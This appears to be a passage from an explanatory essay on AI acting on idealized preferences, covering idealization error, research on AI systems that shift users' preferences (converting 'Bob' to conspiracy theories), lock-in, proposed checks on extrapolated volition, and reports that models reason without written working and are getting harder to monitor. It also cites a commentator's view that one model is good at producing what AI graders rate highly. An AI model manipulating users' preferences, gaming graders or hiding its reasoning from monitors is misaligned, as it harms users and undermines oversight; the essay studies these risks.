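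Part of the difference is that the patient understands the danger, and Fred may not. The helpers' actions also differ, because a genie that refuses a fatal wish leaves Fred as he was, free to wish for something else, while a surgeon who operates against a patient's will cuts into their body. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that distant future selves should find it easier to object than to command. A helper can refuse to take part in something disastrous on fairly weak evidence about what the person would want on reflection, but would need much stronger grounds to do something to a person who is refusing it. If the person understands the choice and it concerns their own body, even an accurate prediction that they will change their mind isn't enough.

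## Which risks grow as idealization deepens

A doctor who expects a patient to regret refusing an operation may be wrong. The further an idealization goes beyond what the patient said, the more predictions it depends on, and any of them can be wrong.

Deeper idealization removes some risks. An assistant that takes every want as it stands will pour petrol for someone who thinks it is gin, send a furious resignation letter at midnight, and let a woman with circular preferences pay a trader £30 for swaps that return her to the flat she started with. Accurate information, a night's sleep and a consistent ranking would prevent these mistakes, but each correction can introduce a new error.

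### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a request is mistaken with probability 0.4. Each step of idealization halves the chance that the mistake survives, but has a 5% chance of distorting what the person wants. Adding the two kinds of failure together gives the loss after d steps:

loss(d) = 0.4 × 0.5^d + 1 − 0.95^d

The first term is the chance that the original mistake remains, and the rest is the chance that at least one step has distorted the result.

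| Steps | Mistake remains | Loss with 5% distortion per step | Loss with 1% distortion per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.050 | **0.193** | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.210 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.239 | **0.062** |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.271 | 0.065 |

With 5% distortion the best depth is three steps, and with 1% it is five. The early steps help most because there is still a large mistake to correct. Later steps correct very little but distort just as often.

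If the person notices and rejects four distortions in five, her veto cuts the rate from 5% to 1%, which makes two further steps worthwhile. But she can only do this while she understands what the AI is proposing.

The model leaves out how bad each failure is. If a distortion does four times as much harm as an uncorrected mistake, even the first step gains nothing at the 5% rate. The model also gives every step the same risk, although picturing a thousand years of reflection is surely harder than reading an inventory. If the distortion rate starts at 1% and doubles with each step, the best depth falls from five to three. Errors are also independent in the model, whereas a mistaken guess about someone's character would affect every later step.

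A more basic problem is that nobody knows the error rates. For a shallow correction, researchers can estimate them by telling people the facts and comparing their answers with the prediction, but they can't use this method to test a prediction of what someone would want after centuries of reflection.

### Decisions left to the extrapolator

Some distortions arise because somebody has to make decisions that the person never made. For the woman with circular preferences, somebody had to choose among three equally consistent rankings. In the model of the EU referendum, the researcher had to decide whether a better-informed voter would still be authoritarian. In the example of liberty and security, the order of the arguments determined the result.

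If each step of idealization offers only two defensible options, ten steps allow 1,024 different results. A dishonest designer could pick a favourite, but even an honest one who chooses whatever seems reasonable at each step might end up with an idealized person who thinks much like the designer.

The person's objections also carry less weight. Someone who doesn't like the lemonade can say so, and the friend will treat that as better evidence than the guess. But an AI serving a wiser version of him can dismiss his protest as what a less informed person would say, and this becomes easier the more the wiser version is supposed to know.

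### When the AI can change the judge

An assistant used every day can also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

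The standard mathematics of reward-driven AI scores every action with one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues let the function change with the person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can influence.

In the simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would convert him. He rates being shown them at −100 before his conversion and at +100 each time afterwards. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him scores −100 over one step, zero over two and +100 over three. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

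The same numbers would fit a man who dreads his first visit to the gym and loves every later one. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Nothing in the model distinguishes mind-hacking from insight, so the designer has to make that judgment.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would hate living as one. The table shows six of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

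| Whose preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh his first one |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | It keeps Derek writing poetry long after he has come to hate it |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping anyone's preferences improve, and can still push Derek into poetry |
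| Those of one privileged self, chosen by the designer | The designer may choose badly, and the AI can still move the person away from that self |
| Those of every self the person could become | It may have to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in the fifth row. If Derek's idealized self also ranks poetry above happiness, an AI serving that self will push the actual Derek into a life that makes him reject the ideal. An AI that serves a person's idealized preferences can still lead the person to change in ways those preferences don't support.

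The last row is their own proposal. The AI may act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, no action passes this test, since either the converted Bob or the original one would object.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either could lead to unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. Their analysis assumes that the AI already knows every preference and how each would change, so better prediction wouldn't solve the problem. It also covers only selves the person could really become. Many idealized selves fall outside that group, and Carroll and colleagues expect those to require still more value judgments.

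### More time to influence someone

Planning further ahead can reduce an AI's bad influence as well as increase it. An AI that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait because people click on it, while one that plans further ahead learns that clickbait makes people trust it less. But planning further ahead also lets an AI benefit from influence that works slowly. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the person would give higher average ratings after the change than they ever could before it, an AI that maximizes those ratings will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

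This complicates the case for judging advice after its consequences, because the AI may have influenced the judgment by then. Someone can later discover that a chatbot lied about a television, but a companion that talks to someone every evening for a year has had all that time to influence their verdict. Likewise, an AI can tell Fred which box holds the diamond in a minute, but one that guides him through long reflection chooses which books he reads and which doubts to raise before it asks whether he approves.

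Kanwal and Tran use Carroll and colleagues' framework to treat alignment as the problem of governing how preferences change. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, any of which may change through interaction with an AI. Even asking a person what they want can shape the answer. They also review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A careful assistant has the most reason to ask in those cases. Asking is still much better than guessing, but an assistant that asks the same question every week shouldn't count each answer as new evidence.

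Influence can also keep people as they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, serving those preferences will keep him one. If he later drifts away from those beliefs by chance, the AI will draw him back. Regularly updating the AI on his preferences may not help, because Bob, still a conspiracy theorist, will say he is happy with what he has.

Lock-in is a danger at any depth of idealization. A shallow target can lock in today's mistakes, as the ancient Greeks might have locked in their ideal of glorious death in battle. A deep target could lock in an error of extrapolation, which might be harder to correct because the AI would regard people's later complaints as less considered than its existing verdict. In both cases, the damage depends on whether people can still change the AI's goal after it starts acting.

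### Should anyone look at the answer?

Checking the result before acting on it can catch a flawed program, but it also lets people reject a sound result that offends their current values. Arbital uses the Greeks again to illustrate this. Suppose they are wise enough to program an AI with coherent extrapolated volition instead of their own values. They look at the future it has worked out and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in it. Overriding the result would lose the benefit of looking beyond their current values, but if they refuse on principle to look and their program has a flaw, the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

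As idealization deepens, people's reactions become a less reliable way to tell a good result from a broken one. Both can look equally wrong to people because their values are part of what the process is correcting. If a friend guesses what you want and brings lemonade, your puzzled look is a reliable sign of a mistake. But after a thousand years of extrapolation, even a successful process might produce some horror.

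Even a correct answer could leave the Greeks in a world with no place for what they admired. Rosati's doubt about authority applies to them because they may have no reason to care what a wiser Greek would want if they share none of that person's concerns. Their grandchildren might be grateful, but an AI that acted for that reason would be serving the grandchildren instead of the Greeks.

Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person looks at the simulated future and answers only "proceed" or "stop". The programmers would learn nothing else after a "stop", so they couldn't keep adjusting the AI until it produced a future they liked. In the entry's example, the volunteer sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". This limits the temptation to interfere, but it also denies the programmers the information they would need to repair a fault. A Greek volunteer might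 also still stop a good future. Looking is itself risky, because the simulated future could contain things that would manipulate whoever saw them.

A more elaborate check is meant for the case where most of extrapolated humanity is selfish, perhaps happy to create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors separately and give their extrapolated selves a single yes-or-no vote on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they voted no, the AI would try again, leaving out anyone whose extrapolated self would ignore everybody else if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated selves rejected that result too, the AI would shut down safely.

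This might stop a cruel majority, but it would give the contributors a privilege nobody else has. It offers much less protection against a faulty extrapolator, because the same extrapolator would produce both the result and the voters who judge it. For example, an AI that wrongly concluded that people want paperclips could easily also conclude that the contributors approve.

### Predicting what experts think after discussion

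If people can't judge the answer, they need some other reason to trust the AI that produced it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to a very shallow extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored them, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. AI models saw two proposals at a time and had to pick the one a researcher had preferred after the discussion.

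The test uses 92 pairs in which the researcher was strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected by chance. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 scored only 48% at its low effort setting, so it needed a lot of reasoning to reach 60%.

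The models failed in familiar ways. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. An extrapolator with these biases would add its own order effects to the person's.

Baig and colleagues also checked how often researchers agreed with colleagues from outside their own discussion. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49% afterwards, though it was 68% among those who felt strongly confident. So the discussions did not bring the group as a whole closer together, and for many of the proposals there may have been no shared considered view for a model to predict.

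With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Research proposals are also an unusual thing to have preferences about. An assistant with years of someone's messages might predict what that person wants much better than a model predicts a stranger's taste in experiments.

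Still, the low scores don't reflect a general lack of ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A benchmark decided whether a method worked, but no benchmark exists for what a person would want after long reflection. An AI could therefore be excellent at measurable research and poor at predicting what that person would want, without anyone finding out.

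Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar gap in GPT-6.2 Astra. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but the combination would be bad in an extrapolator, particularly if another AI were checking its work.

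### Reading the extrapolator's reasoning

People who can't evaluate a conclusion may still be able to follow the steps that led to it. A parent who finds the idea of closing every school absurd could look for the point where the argument went wrong. This requires monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

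AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they expected.

Models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

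Mathematics is convenient for measuring this because an answer is right or wrong however the model reached it. A claim about what parents would want after centuries of reflection can't be checked independently, so the reasoning is most of the evidence for it. If an AI reached that claim without writing down any reasoning, it could still produce a persuasive argument afterwards. The parents could look for flaws in the argument, but they couldn't tell whether it was the reason for the AI's conclusion.
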